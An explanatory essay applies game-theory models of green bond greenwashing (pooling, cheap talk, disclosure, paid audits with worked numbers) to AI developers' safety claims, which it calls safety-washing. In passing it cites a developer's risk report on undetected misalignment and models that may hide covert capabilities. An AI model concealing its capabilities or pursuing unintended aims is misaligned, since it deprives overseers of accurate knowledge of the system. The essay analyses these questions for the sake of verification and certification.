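# Greenwashing as rational behaviour: what game theory about green bond labels suggests for certifying AI safety claims

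## Green bonds, AI safety claims and the game that compares them

A bond is a tradable loan that the issuer, usually a company, a bank or a government, repays with interest by a set date. The issuer of a green bond promises to spend the money on environmental projects, such as wind farms or electric buses. Some investors pay slightly more for a green bond than for an ordinary one, which gives issuers a reason to claim the label for bonds that do not merit it. Karim Henide's *Green lemons* (2021) and *Voluntary disclosure and adverse selection* (2022) model this problem as a game between issuers who know what they are selling and investors who do not. The same game may describe AI developers, who make safety claims that their customers and regulators struggle to check. Henide wrote only about bonds, though, so the extension to AI is an inference, and each premise needs its own test.

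### What the green label promises

Most green bond issuers follow the *Green Bond Principles* (2025), voluntary guidelines from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body. Under these guidelines, issuers must put the proceeds, or an equal sum, only into eligible green projects. The issuer should describe the projects in the bond's legal documents, explain how it chose them, track the money, and report every year until it has allocated all of it. The list of eligible categories is open-ended and includes renewable energy and water management. ICMA takes no position on which green technologies are best.

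The pledge covers only how the money is used. In a standard green bond, repayment depends on the issuer as a whole, so investors still get their money if the wind farm fails but the company thrives. If the company goes bankrupt, they have no special claim on the wind farm, even if it is doing well. A green bond and an ordinary bond from the same issuer, on the same terms, therefore carry the same credit risk and pay out the same cash. As Henide points out, an investor who pays extra for the green bond gets no additional financial claim. Traders call the price difference the greenium.

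Issuers usually attach the green label themselves, and ICMA leaves the classification to them. Its disclaimer states that the principles "do not create any rights in, or liability to, any person". Henide adds that issuers commonly state in their documents that they accept no responsibility if the money is spent on anything other than the pledged projects. This mattered less at the start, when the issuers were public bodies that investors could reasonably trust, such as the World Bank and the European Investment Bank. Profit-seeking companies followed, and by 2021 total issuance had passed $1 trillion.

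An external review is an outside firm's opinion on the label. ICMA recommends, but does not require, a review before the sale of whether the issuer's plans fit the principles, and a check afterwards on where the money went. The European Union has since created a stricter optional label. According to Henide, most reviews happen once, before the sale or soon after it, and the reviewer works from public documents about what the issuer intends to do. Investors still rely on these reviews, and Henide cites survey evidence that outside certification reassures them more than their own checks do.

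### What AI developers claim, and what outsiders can check

Safety claims about AI come in several forms, and they differ a good deal in how far a stranger can test them.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). An older document, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation. Anyone can read such a text and compare it with the law or with last year's version, but it is much harder to see whether staff follow it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing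 catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, so they are badly placed to judge how well the team works.

A system card describes a developer's tests of a particular model and its judgement of the risks. The current example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The card covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the model's reliability as an agent. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it also has a section on a capabilities report by METR, an outside evaluation group. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable and see which requests it refuses, but only approved organisations can try Mythos, where Anthropic has relaxed some of the safeguards.

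Even a precise number can be impossible for outsiders to verify. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use" and reported that its safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. A user can see a safeguard trigger, but only Anthropic can count the sessions needed to calculate that average.

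Developers also publish single evaluation results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concludes that the company's Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This label is unusual because the seller is disclosing a danger and, under its own rules, must then add stronger safeguards. A sceptic would worry more about a finding that a model falls below a threshold. An outsider needs the model with its safeguards off to properly repeat the test behind either finding.

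Certificates are the closest counterpart to an external review. The most obvious example is certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its framework, which is a weaker claim than saying it holds a certificate. A buyer can check that a certificate exists and what it covers, but an ISO 42001 certificate covers management procedure, so it gives little information about how a given model will behave.

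The most ambitious safety claims are whole arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the safety case, a structured argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company has not reached. Much of the evidence for such arguments is in training records and internal monitoring, and Anthropic redacts parts of its report before publication.

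Brundage, Avin and colleagues, several of whom then worked at AI companies, had already complained in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that outsiders often lack the means to tell whether a developer acts on its stated principles. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. "Safe for general use" fits that definition poorly. The 5 per cent figure has the right form, but the company keeps the evidence for it private.

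### Greenwashing and safety-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. The parallel term for AI, "safetywashing", spread through *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, although a commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. The post begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which, by one critical book's account, spends far more on advertising the preserve than on maintaining it. It then predicts that as AI safety attracts money and attention, more people will present their projects as safer than they are. Its example is a start-up that called its plan to train models on every available software interface the "safest path to general intelligence".

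In everyday use, "greenwashing" includes selective emphasis on real benefits. Chevron's butterflies, for example, are real, and its advertisements need not contain a false sentence. *Safetywashing* also suggests that the towel signs may do a little good. A game with two kinds of product can represent only a simpler case. In this narrower sense, greenwashing is claiming a green label for something that is not green, and safety-washing is claiming more safety for a system or developer than the facts support.

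### Akerlof's used cars

The game goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). A lemon is a car with hidden faults. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

A version with two qualities, which follows the one in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), shows what happens next. Write *G* for what a good car is worth to a buyer, *B* for what a lemon is worth, and *p* for the share of lemons. Let *G* = 100, *B* = 90 and *p* = 0.4. A buyer who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most the average:

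(1 − *p*)*G* + *pB* = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96.

An owner who values a good car at 95 still sells, but one who values it at 98 keeps it, even though a buyer who knew it was good would have paid 99. If every owner of a good car values it at 98, only lemons remain on sale, and the price drops to 90 once buyers realise this.

Akerlof also gave a more extreme example, in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and buyers value each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off. Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest trade it prevents as well as the cheated buyer's loss.

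Akerlof's market becomes a Bayesian game once the sellers can say something about their cars. John Harsanyi introduced such games in the late 1960s to model players who lack information about one another and have to act on probabilities. The relevant variant here is the signalling game, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes as having an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. The sender's private information is its **type**, which in this market is whether the car is good. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees the message but not the type, then acts, for instance by naming a price. A label is such a message, whether the seller wrote it alone or paid somebody to confirm it.

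An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires the receiver to update beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, wherever the rule applies. It does not apply to messages that nobody sends. If every seller says "good car", Bayes' rule does not determine what the buyer should believe about a seller who says nothing, so the theorist has to specify that belief.

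In a **pooling equilibrium**, both types send the same message. Every owner says "good car", the buyer learns nothing, and the price stays at 96. In a **separating equilibrium**, the types send different messages, so the buyer can pay 100 for a good car and 90 for a lemon. In an intermediate case, all owners of good cars and half the owners of lemons make the claim. A car with the claim is then good with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and worth 97.5. The other lemon owners would need a reason to keep quiet, such as a fine.

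Separation always needs a reason of that kind. The classic example comes from Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 economics Nobel with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz. In Spence's model, a degree adds nothing to a worker's productivity, but able workers find it easier to earn, so employers can take it as evidence of ability. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that this works only if a degree is sufficiently harder for less able workers to earn. It also notes another equilibrium in the same labour market, in which employers ignore degrees and nobody gets one. Henide applies this reasoning to green bond issuers, who pool when labels are free and unchecked but can separate when they must pay for a good enough audit.

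### Carrying the game over to AI

| In the game | Green bonds | AI safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Issuer | Developer |
| Product | Bond | AI system |
| Type, hidden from the buyer | Green or not | As safe as claimed or not |
| Label | Green pledge, with or without external review | Framework, system card, evaluation result or certificate |
| Buyer | Investor | Customer or regulator |
| Premium, *V* = *G* − *B* | Greenium | Whatever a trusted safety claim earns |
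| False claim | Greenwashing | Safety-washing |

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) has already applied Akerlof's idea to AI quality in general, in a user study of a simulated market where some AI systems are lemons. Quality there means both accuracy and how well a system copes with new cases. Some lemons score well on external accuracy tests but cope badly with anything new, and their sellers have a strong incentive to publish the score. In this set-up, a low-accuracy badge always identifies a lemon, but some lemons earn a high-accuracy badge. A safety label could easily have the same defect if its tests measure only part of what buyers mean by safe.

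Each row of the table is a hypothesis, and some look weaker than others. A regulator pays nothing for the system, so the "premium" it offers would have to be something like permission to sell. Safety also comes in degrees and depends on who uses the system and for what, so it fits awkwardly into two types.

The comparison may be weakest in the row for type, because the game requires a seller who knows what it is selling. A bond issuer generally does know whether it plans to build a wind farm, but Anthropic lists among the limitations in its risk report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A developer in that position resembles Akerlof's buyer of a new car, who hasn't driven it long enough to learn whether it is a lemon and could sincerely resell it as a good one.

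## Free labels: why a false claim pays when nobody checks

In Henide's game, every issuer knows whether its bond is green, while buyers know only how common green bonds are. This difference in knowledge is enough to make greenwashing universal, even if no investor is gullible and no issuer is unusually dishonest. Henide does not consider sellers that do not know their own product.

### The price when buyers cannot tell

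The players are a large number of issuers and a large number of buyers. All of them are risk neutral, which means that they care about their average gain and not about how much it varies. An issuer decides whether to sell a bond. If it sells, it receives the price *P*, and if it does not, it receives nothing. The buyer's gain is what the bond is worth minus *P*. The numbers from the used-car example carry over, with green bonds in place of good cars: *G* = 100, *B* = 90 and *p* = 0.4. (The gap of 10 keeps the arithmetic easy; real greeniums are far smaller.)

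Buyers bid against each other until the price reaches the average worth of a bond, *pB* + (1 − *p*)*G*, which is again 96. If one buyer offers 94, another can offer 95 and still expect a gain, but anyone who bids 97 loses 1 on average. Both types of issuer accept 96. The green issuer knows that its bond is worth more, but in this version of the game its only alternative is to raise no money.

### Why every issuer says "green"

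Henide then lets issuers label their debt "green" or "non-green", or send no message. Each option is free, and there is no legal remedy against a false label.

Suppose investors trust the label at first, so they pay 100 for a bond with it and 90 for a bond without it. An issuer of a non-green bond gets 90 by being honest and 100 by lying, so it lies. As other issuers do the same, a smaller share of labelled bonds is green, and the price of a labelled bond drops. When half the non-green issuers have adopted the label, a labelled bond is worth 97.5, so an honest non-green issuer can still gain 7.5 by lying. This continues until every non-green issuer uses the label. Labelled bonds then have the same mix of green and non-green as the whole market, and investors pay 96 for them.

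No issuer has a reason to change its behaviour. A non-green issuer that drops the label gets 90 if investors take that as an admission that it isn't green, and 96 at best if they read nothing into it. A green issuer would like to prove that it is green, but a non-green issuer can copy any message it sends for free.

If buyers could see each bond's type, green issuers would get 100 and the others 90. Because buyers can't, each green issuer gets 4 less and each non-green issuer gets 6 more. In a market of 100 bonds, the 60 green issuers lose 240 in total and the 40 non-green issuers gain the same amount. Investors as a group pay exactly what the bonds are worth, although those who end up with non-green bonds overpay by 6. The financial loss therefore falls on the honest issuers. Henide also describes an environmental loss, because an investor who bought a non-green bond by mistake could have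 funded a green project with the same money.

Investors break even only because they know *p*. If they believed that just one bond in ten was non-green, they would pay 99 for bonds worth 96 on average and lose 3 on each. Bond investors can at least study past issues to estimate *p*, but a hospital choosing between AI systems would find it much harder to estimate what share of safety claims are false.

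Henide also treats *p* as fixed, which is optimistic. Both types get 96, so an issuer gains nothing from turning a non-green project into a green one. If green projects cost more and issuers can choose which kind to run, *p* should gradually rise and the price should fall towards 90. The same concern applies to AI developers, who can choose how much to spend on safety.

### Cheap talk

The reasoning behind this result comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. They studied cheap talk, economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. Their conclusion was less pessimistic than Henide's use of it may suggest.

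A department head knows the right budget for a project, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a finance director has to set it. The director wants to set the right budget, but the head wants 0.1 more. Any budget is equally likely to be the right one, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget set and the one it wants. If the director believed exact figures, the head would inflate them, so the director can't rely on them. A vague message can still work. The head could say only "small" when the right budget is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above, and the director would then set the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A head whose project needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the head truthfully says "small". Once the head wants 0.25 or more above the right budget, the director learns nothing even from vague messages.

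Cheap talk can therefore convey more when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. Bond issuers and investors are an extreme case of conflicting interests, because an issuer wants the highest possible price whatever its bond is like. If two messages in use fetched different prices, every issuer sending the lower-priced one would switch to the other. So all messages in use must fetch the same price, which is the market average of 96.

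This argument determines the price but not what issuers say. Henide states that the only equilibrium is for both types to say "green". But it is also an equilibrium for all issuers to stay silent while investors ignore any label, or for every issuer to toss a coin to decide what to say. The price is 96 in each case, so Henide is right about the outcome. In practice "green" is the obvious thing to say, since a free label pays off if even a few investors take it at face value.

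An AI developer and its customers probably share more interests than an issuer and its investors. A developer that sells a model to a hospital may lose the contract, or end up in court, if the model fails there. It therefore has some reason to be truthful about which tasks the model does badly, even if nobody can check. But a developer would like every buyer to believe a general assurance that the model is safe, whether or not it is true.

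### When sellers cannot lie

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) covers the opposite case, in which sellers may stay silent but anything they say must be true. A green issuer says "green" and gets 100. A non-green issuer can admit the truth or stay silent, and gets 90 either way, because investors realise that a green issuer would have spoken up. Henide counts the non-green issuer's two choices as separate equilibria, and investors can tell the bonds apart in both.

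The logic is easier to see with more than two grades. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of bond, worth 100, 97, 93 and 90. If every issuer stays silent, investors pay the average value of 95, so issuers of the two best kinds disclose their grade. The remaining bonds are worth 91.5 on average, so issuers of the 93 bonds disclose too. That leaves only the worst kind, and investors pay 90 for any bond whose issuer stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

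Unravelling works only if buyers know that the seller has the information and could reveal it at no cost. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon showed in 1988 that it stops early when a silent seller might have nothing to reveal. This is a problem for AI evaluations, even if developers never fabricate test results. A customer who knows that a developer ran a particular test can draw conclusions from a missing score. But the developer may not have run the test, and it may have skipped the test to prevent customers from drawing those conclusions.

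Henide takes Milgrom's result mainly as encouragement that the problem has a solution. The result doesn't show how to hold issuers to the truth, which paid audits are meant to do.

### Sellers who can stay out

Bond issuers in Henide's game sell at 96 because they get nothing if they don't sell. Henide contrasts them with company owners considering a sale. Owners who don't sell still have the company, so the owners of a good one refuse 96 and the price drops to 90, as it did for Akerlof's cars. The owners of a bad one may or may not sell at 90, since they are equally well off either way.

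A company that decides against a green bond can usually sell an ordinary one, so the assumption that an issuer gains nothing by staying out is convenient but doubtful. If an ordinary bond fetches 90, a labelled bond at 96 is still the better deal for both types, as long as the label is free.

The label may not be free for an issuer that intends to honour it. Flammer (2021), in *Corporate green bonds*, notes that a green pledge restricts what a company can do with the money. The same article quotes the investment chief of Japan's government pension fund, who called green bonds "costly and complicated and cumbersome" for issuers. Suppose that honouring the pledge costs a green issuer 7. If investors trusted the label, the issuer would keep 93 and would use it. At the pooled price it keeps only 89, so it sells an ordinary bond for 90 instead. A greenwasher avoids the 7 by not honouring the pledge.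 If all green issuers face a cost above 6, they all abandon the label, and the price of a labelled bond falls to 90.

Henide's withdrawal problem can affect bonds. Honest issuers would stop using the green label but keep borrowing, and the wind farms might still get built with ordinary debt.

### A developer that can hold a model back

An AI developer that decides not to release a finished model can still use it in its own research, sell it later or offer it to a few customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. In this respect, the developer seems more like a company's owner than a bond issuer. But a model, unlike a sound company, loses much of its value when rivals release better ones, and the developer may need the revenue from releasing it to pay for its next model.

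Let *r* be the value a developer gets from holding its model back. In the running example, the developer of a safe model releases it if *r* is below 96 and keeps it if *r* is above 96. A start-up with one product and little cash has a low *r*, so Henide's bond version fits it well. The start-up will sell at the pooled price even though that price underpays it. A rich developer with valuable in-house uses for the model may be closer to the owner of a good company, and has less reason to sell if buyers refuse to pay extra for real safety.

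Neither version covers the most obvious reason for a careful developer to hold a model back: it did badly in safety tests. In this case the bad products leave the market, whereas in Akerlof's market the good ones do. Suppose there are 100 models, 40 of them less safe than their developers would claim. Careful developers built 20 of those 40 and withhold them. Of the 80 models that reach the market, 20 are unsafe, so *p* falls to 0.25 and the pooled price rises to 97.5. Every remaining seller gains 1.5, including careless developers with unsafe models, while the careful developers earn nothing from the 20 models they withheld.

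Customers may also struggle to tell why a developer has delayed a model. Saying "We are holding it back because it is dangerous" flatters the developer, because it implies that the model is powerful. A delay loses revenue, so it is harder to fake than a label. But a developer whose model is not ready has to delay it anyway, and can attribute the delay to caution without losing any more revenue.

### What green bond issuers do afterwards

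Taken literally, Henide's game implies that every issuer claims the green label, which does not happen. In *Growth of the green bond market and greenhouse gas emissions*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Demski, Dong and colleagues (2025) put the stock of green bonds at nearly $3 trillion in 2024 and described it as still small beside the corporate bond market. Most issuers of ordinary bonds leave a cheap label unused. Something must put them off, whether paperwork, fear for their reputation or the small reward.

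A weaker form of the prediction is that issuers that use the label are no greener than similar companies that don't. Researchers have mostly tested this by tracking a company's greenhouse gas emissions after it issues its first green bond.

Flammer studied 225 listed companies that issued green bonds between 2013 and 2018. She paired each with a company in the same country and industry that had issued only ordinary bonds, choosing the closest match on size, profitability, environmental rating and several other measures. From the second year after the issue, the green bond issuers had cut their CO2 emissions by about 13 tonnes per $1 million of assets relative to their matches, a fall of roughly 13 per cent. The bonds averaged $0.26 billion and the companies' assets averaged $33.5 billion, so the bonds were too small to explain much of the fall. Flammer interprets a green bond as a signal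 of the company's wider environmental commitment.

Companies whose bonds had third-party certification cut emissions by about 14 tonnes per $1 million of assets. For companies with uncertified bonds, the estimate was 2 tonnes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The uncertified label is the closest match in the data to Henide's free, unchecked label, so this result fits the pooling prediction fairly well.

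Mao (2024), in *Decoding Corporate Green Bonds*, studied 1,122 bonds from companies outside the financial sector. The issuers' emissions per dollar of assets fell by 8 per cent compared with other companies in the same country and industry. To test whether the bonds caused the fall, Mao used changes in how much extra investors in general were paying for green bonds. When they pay more, companies have an extra reason to issue that should have little to do with their existing plans for emissions. Mao found no significant reduction due to the bonds themselves. The early issuers were mostly companies that would have made the green investments anyway.

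That is disappointing for anyone who hopes green bonds reduce emissions, but it is evidence against pooling. A label can be informative without changing how a company behaves, just as a degree in Spence's model can signal a worker's ability without raising it. If green companies are the ones that issue green bonds, investors can learn something from the label.

Results are more mixed in the largest of these samples of companies. Demski and colleagues followed 736 issuers from 2011 to 2022 and measured direct emissions per dollar of revenue. One year after a company's first green bond, these were about 21 per cent lower on average, but only carbon-intensive industries improved. In other industries, emissions per dollar did not fall, and they were significantly higher three or more years after the first bond. Demski and colleagues also cite earlier work from the same institution, which found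 that up to 2018 the label carried little information about an issuer's emissions. That finding is hard to reconcile with Flammer's results, which cover the same years, though the earlier work did not separate certified from uncertified bonds.

Studies disagree about whether heavy polluters cut their emissions after issuing green bonds. Aswani and Rajgopal (2025), in *Rethinking the Value and Emission Implications of Green Bonds*, analysed bonds issued between 2013 and 2022 and found no significant reduction among issuers that had high emissions beforehand. The disagreement may come partly from how emissions are measured, because a growing company can emit less per dollar of revenue while its total emissions stay the same.

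### How many issuers get worse

Averages can hide a lot of greenwashing. *Greenwashing in the Corporate Green Bond Markets* (Leung, Wan and Wong, 2022), a Hong Kong Monetary Authority memorandum, counts individual companies instead. It compares each issuer's average emissions per dollar of revenue before and after its first green bond, and classes the issuer as a greenwasher if the figure rose. The summary puts the share of greenwashers at "about one-third", but a footnote gives 149 companies out of 371, which is 40 per cent.

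That happens to equal *p* in the running example, but it is a poor estimate of the share of false labels. The study had no comparison group, and emissions per dollar vary widely for reasons unrelated to any bond. The median change was a fall of less than 1 tonne per $1 million of revenue, while the standard deviation was 248 tonnes, so many companies would see a rise even if all of them were sincere. The test also doesn't measure greenwashing in the narrow sense used here, because an electricity company can spend all its green bond money on a wind farm, as promised, and run its coal plants harder in the same year.

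The study started with 643 listed issuers but dropped 272, mainly because they lacked emissions figures. By Milgrom's reasoning, those companies are unlikely to be the cleanest. Among the rest, the estimated chance that a bond came from a greenwasher was 46 per cent where the issuer had disclosed none of its emissions and 25 per cent where it had disclosed them all. Investors would apparently have been right to treat non-disclosure as a bad sign, although the emissions figures for companies that disclose little are probably estimates.

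Investors did seem to notice some of this. A typical greenwasher, as Leung and colleagues define it, had a 73 per cent chance of issuing another green bond, compared with 80 per cent for other issuers, and paid more when it did. Henide's issuers sell once and disappear, so they never face these consequences. Mao likewise argues that companies planning to return to the market stay honest because they could be shut out of it.

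### Where the money goes

All these studies judge a bond by the emissions of the whole company, which is a weakness. Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez (2025), in *The carbon footprint of green bonds*, looked instead at the projects funded by 280 bonds from European companies. For every €1 million invested, the average bond's projects emitted about 27 tonnes of CO2 and avoided about 271 tonnes that other sources would have emitted without them. Every bond in the sample avoided some emissions. The money raised averaged only 3 per cent of the issuer's size, so effects on this scale can easily go unnoticed in company-wide figures. Certified bonds did not fund more carbon-efficient projects than the rest, which weakens the case that only certified labels mean anything.

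This sample appears to contain no false labels, but the study could include only bonds whose issuers had reported enough detail about their projects, and a greenwasher would have good reason to report as little as possible. Two of its three authors also work for the firm that supplied the project data.

Emissions avoided at one company could still reappear at another, so *Green bonds and carbon emissions* (Flammer, 2023) compared whole US states between 2001 and 2016. Each $1,000 of green bonds per resident was associated with state emissions that were 0.9 to 1.4 per cent lower afterwards, and the link was stronger for certified bonds. That is a small difference for a large amount of bonds, since the average was $216 per resident in years when a state had any. Flammer warns that states may have issued more green bonds because they were turning greener for other reasons.

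The results that cast the most doubt on green bonds come from checking whether the funded projects were new. Lam and Wurgler (2024), in *Green Bonds*, traced the money from the first green bonds of US companies and municipalities, using offering documents, company reports and sometimes the minutes of community meetings. They fully accounted for the money from 60 corporate and 95 municipal bonds, and compared each use with what the issuer had done before.

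| Use of the money | Companies | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Refinancing ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Buying a green asset from another owner | 3% | 2% |
| Expanding a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| Starting a project of a familiar kind | 33% | 25% |
| Starting a project with a new green feature | 2% | 2% |

The biotech company Amgen was one of the few to reach the bottom row, with a trial of electric cars for its sales staff. The chipmaker ADI was more typical. It used its first green bond for a new headquarters with a gold rating for environmental design, but one of its research sites in Ireland already had the same rating.

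None of this is lying. Lam and Wurgler took the issuers' word that the projects were green, and they knew of no allegation that anyone in their sample had spent the money on something else. Mao's accounting data fit with this. Companies tended to hold green bond proceeds in cash for longer than ordinary bond proceeds, used less of the money to refinance old bonds and paid none of it to shareholders.

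Whether green bonds pool therefore depends on what investors think the label means. If it means that the money goes to an eligible project, most labels look true, and the evidence suggests that pooling is far from complete. If it means that the issuer is getting cleaner, the label is a weak and patchy signal, and in Flammer's company data the uncertified label is close to worthless. If it means that the bond makes something new happen, pooling is almost complete. Lam and Wurgler found no sign that investors paid more for bonds with newer projects, or that green funds preferred them. In the running example, buyers who valued only novelty, and knew that 2 per cent of bonds offered it, would bid 90.2.

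AI safety claims can be misunderstood in the same way. A developer might truthfully announce that outside experts tested its new model before release. A customer could take this to mean that the developer is being unusually careful, even if it has run the same tests on every model for years and would have released this one whatever the experts found.

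## Paid audits: when fees and accuracy separate true claims from false ones

Henide's remedy for the free label is to make issuers pay for an audit of it. The idea comes from Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), an accounting paper about company managers who know something their investors don't. Verrecchia kept Milgrom's rule that sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, and added a fixed cost of disclosure, which stops unravelling partway. This cost could be an accountant's bill or the harm to the company when competitors read the news.

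The four equally common kinds of bond in the earlier example are worth 100, 97, 93 and 90. If every issuer stays silent about its bond's grade, investors pay the average, 95. When disclosure costs 2, issuers of the best bonds disclose and keep 98. The other three kinds are worth 93.3 on average, so issuers of 97 bonds also disclose and keep 95. The last two kinds average 91.5, and an issuer of a 93 bond would keep only 91 by disclosing. It stays silent, and investors can't tell its bond from the worst. If disclosure costs 4, only issuers of the best bonds disclose.

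Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) explains that the higher the cost of disclosure, the better a seller's news must be before the seller will disclose it. Verrecchia (1990) found that more precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding it harms the seller more.

In Verrecchia's model the cost keeps information from investors, so it may seem odd that Henide wants to impose one. The difference is in what the money buys. Verrecchia takes honesty for granted, whereas Henide's issuers can lie and the money pays for an audit that may catch them. Every issuer that claims the green label pays the same audit fee, *F*, while it costs nothing to say "non-green" or to stay silent. (Henide's paper switches between *C* and *F* for this fee.)

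### The condition for separation

If an audit never makes mistakes, a green issuer that pays the fee *F* sells its bond at *G* and keeps *G* − *F*. If it doesn't claim the label, investors assume that its bond is not green and pay *B*. The audit is therefore worth buying as long as *F* is no more than the premium, *V* = *G* − *B*. A non-green issuer that claims the label fails the audit, sells at *B* and loses the fee, so even a tiny fee deters it.

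Real audits miss things, so Henide gives the audit an accuracy, *q*, the probability that it exposes a false claim. A true claim always passes because, in Henide's model, the auditor presumes a bond is green unless it finds a discrepancy, and a green bond has none. The auditor publishes its verdict either way, and a bond that fails sells at *B*.

Suppose investors trust the certificate and pay *G* for any bond that has one. A non-green issuer that applies slips through with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it keeps

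(1 − *q*)*G* + *qB* − *F* = *B* + (1 − *q*)*V* − *F*.

It can have *B* by staying silent, so it has no reason to lie if *F* is at least (1 − *q*)*V*. A green issuer always passes, so it still applies if *F* is at most *V*. Together these give Henide's condition for a separating equilibrium:

(1 − *q*)*V* ≤ *F* ≤ *V*.

In the running example, *V* is 10. If the audit catches half of all false claims, *q* is 0.5 and the fee must be between 5 and 10. At a fee of 7, a green issuer keeps 93, which is more than the 90 it would get without the label. A non-green issuer that lies sells at 100 half the time and at 90 the other half, which averages 95, or 88 after the fee. It would get 90 by staying silent, so lying doesn't pay. A more accurate audit widens the range of fees that work. With *q* = 0.9, the fee can be anywhere from 1 to 10.

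The auditor has to charge the fee whether or not the bond passes. If only successful applicants were charged, a liar facing a fee of 7 would gain 3 half the time and lose nothing otherwise, so lying would be profitable at any fee below the whole premium. Mysliveček (2008) notes in *How to Price Imperfect Certification*, which presents a model based on organic farming, that most certification systems charge applicants who fail.

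Henide's assumption that true claims always pass matters because only green issuers apply in a separating equilibrium. If the auditor sometimes failed a green bond, investors would assume that any failed bond was an auditor's mistake and pay 100 for it. Non-green issuers would then apply too, since they would profit even if they failed. Mysliveček explains that this is why Sankar De and Prasad Nabar found no separating equilibrium in a 1991 model in which certifiers publicised failures. Mysliveček avoids the problem by letting the certifier announce only successes, so that investors can't tell failed applicants from producers who never applied. Real investors would probably be less willing to assume that a failed bond was green.

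### When the fee is too low

At a fee of 4, with *q* still at 0.5, separation fails. If only green issuers applied, certified bonds would sell at 100, and a non-green issuer could expect to gain half of 10, less the fee of 4. That is a profit of 1, so some non-green issuers apply. The more that do, the less a certificate is worth, until lying no longer pays:

0.5 × (*price* − 90) = 4, so *price* = 98.

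Investors pay 98 only if four fifths of certified bonds are green, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. In a market of 100 bonds, all 60 green ones pass the audit. They make up four fifths of certified bonds only if 15 non-green bonds also pass, for a total of 75. The audit catches half of the non-green applicants, so 30 of the 40 non-green issuers, or three quarters, must have applied.

At a fee of 3.75 or less, all 40 non-green issuers apply. Half of them pass, so a quarter of the 80 certified bonds are not green, and the price settles at 97.5. The table compares several fees with the unaudited label. The last column gives the difference between what green and non-green issuers keep, which is the most an issuer would spend to turn a non-green project into a green one.

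| Fee (*q* = 0.5) | Non-green issuers that apply | Price of a certified bond | Certified bonds that are not green | Green issuer keeps | Non-green issuer keeps, on average | Reward for being green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, free label | – | 96 (labelled) | 40% (labelled) | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 0 | All | 97.5 | 25% | 97.5 | 93.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | All | 97.5 | 25% | 95.5 | 91.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | Three quarters | 98 | 20% | 94 | 90 | 4 |
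| 5 | None | 100 | 0% | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 8 | None | 100 | 0% | 92 | 90 | 2 |

Raising the fee from 4 to 5 leaves green issuers better off, because the price of a certified bond rises by more than the fee does. It also reduces total spending on audits from 360, paid by 90 applicants, to 300, paid by the 60 green issuers. Raising the fee above 5 only costs green issuers more and weakens the incentive to become one.

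Mysliveček reaches a similar result in a richer model, where farmers decide whether to grow organic food and consumers differ in how much they want it. Low fees attract cheats, higher fees keep them out, and very high fees keep everybody out. If the keenest consumer would pay 100 for organic food and the test gives the wrong answer one time in five, only fees between about 13.5 and 80 separate organic farmers from cheats. Society does best at the bottom of that range. A lower fee would bring in a few more organic farmers, but they have the highest costs and sell to the least interested consumers, while the cheats who pass the test sell to consumers of every kind.

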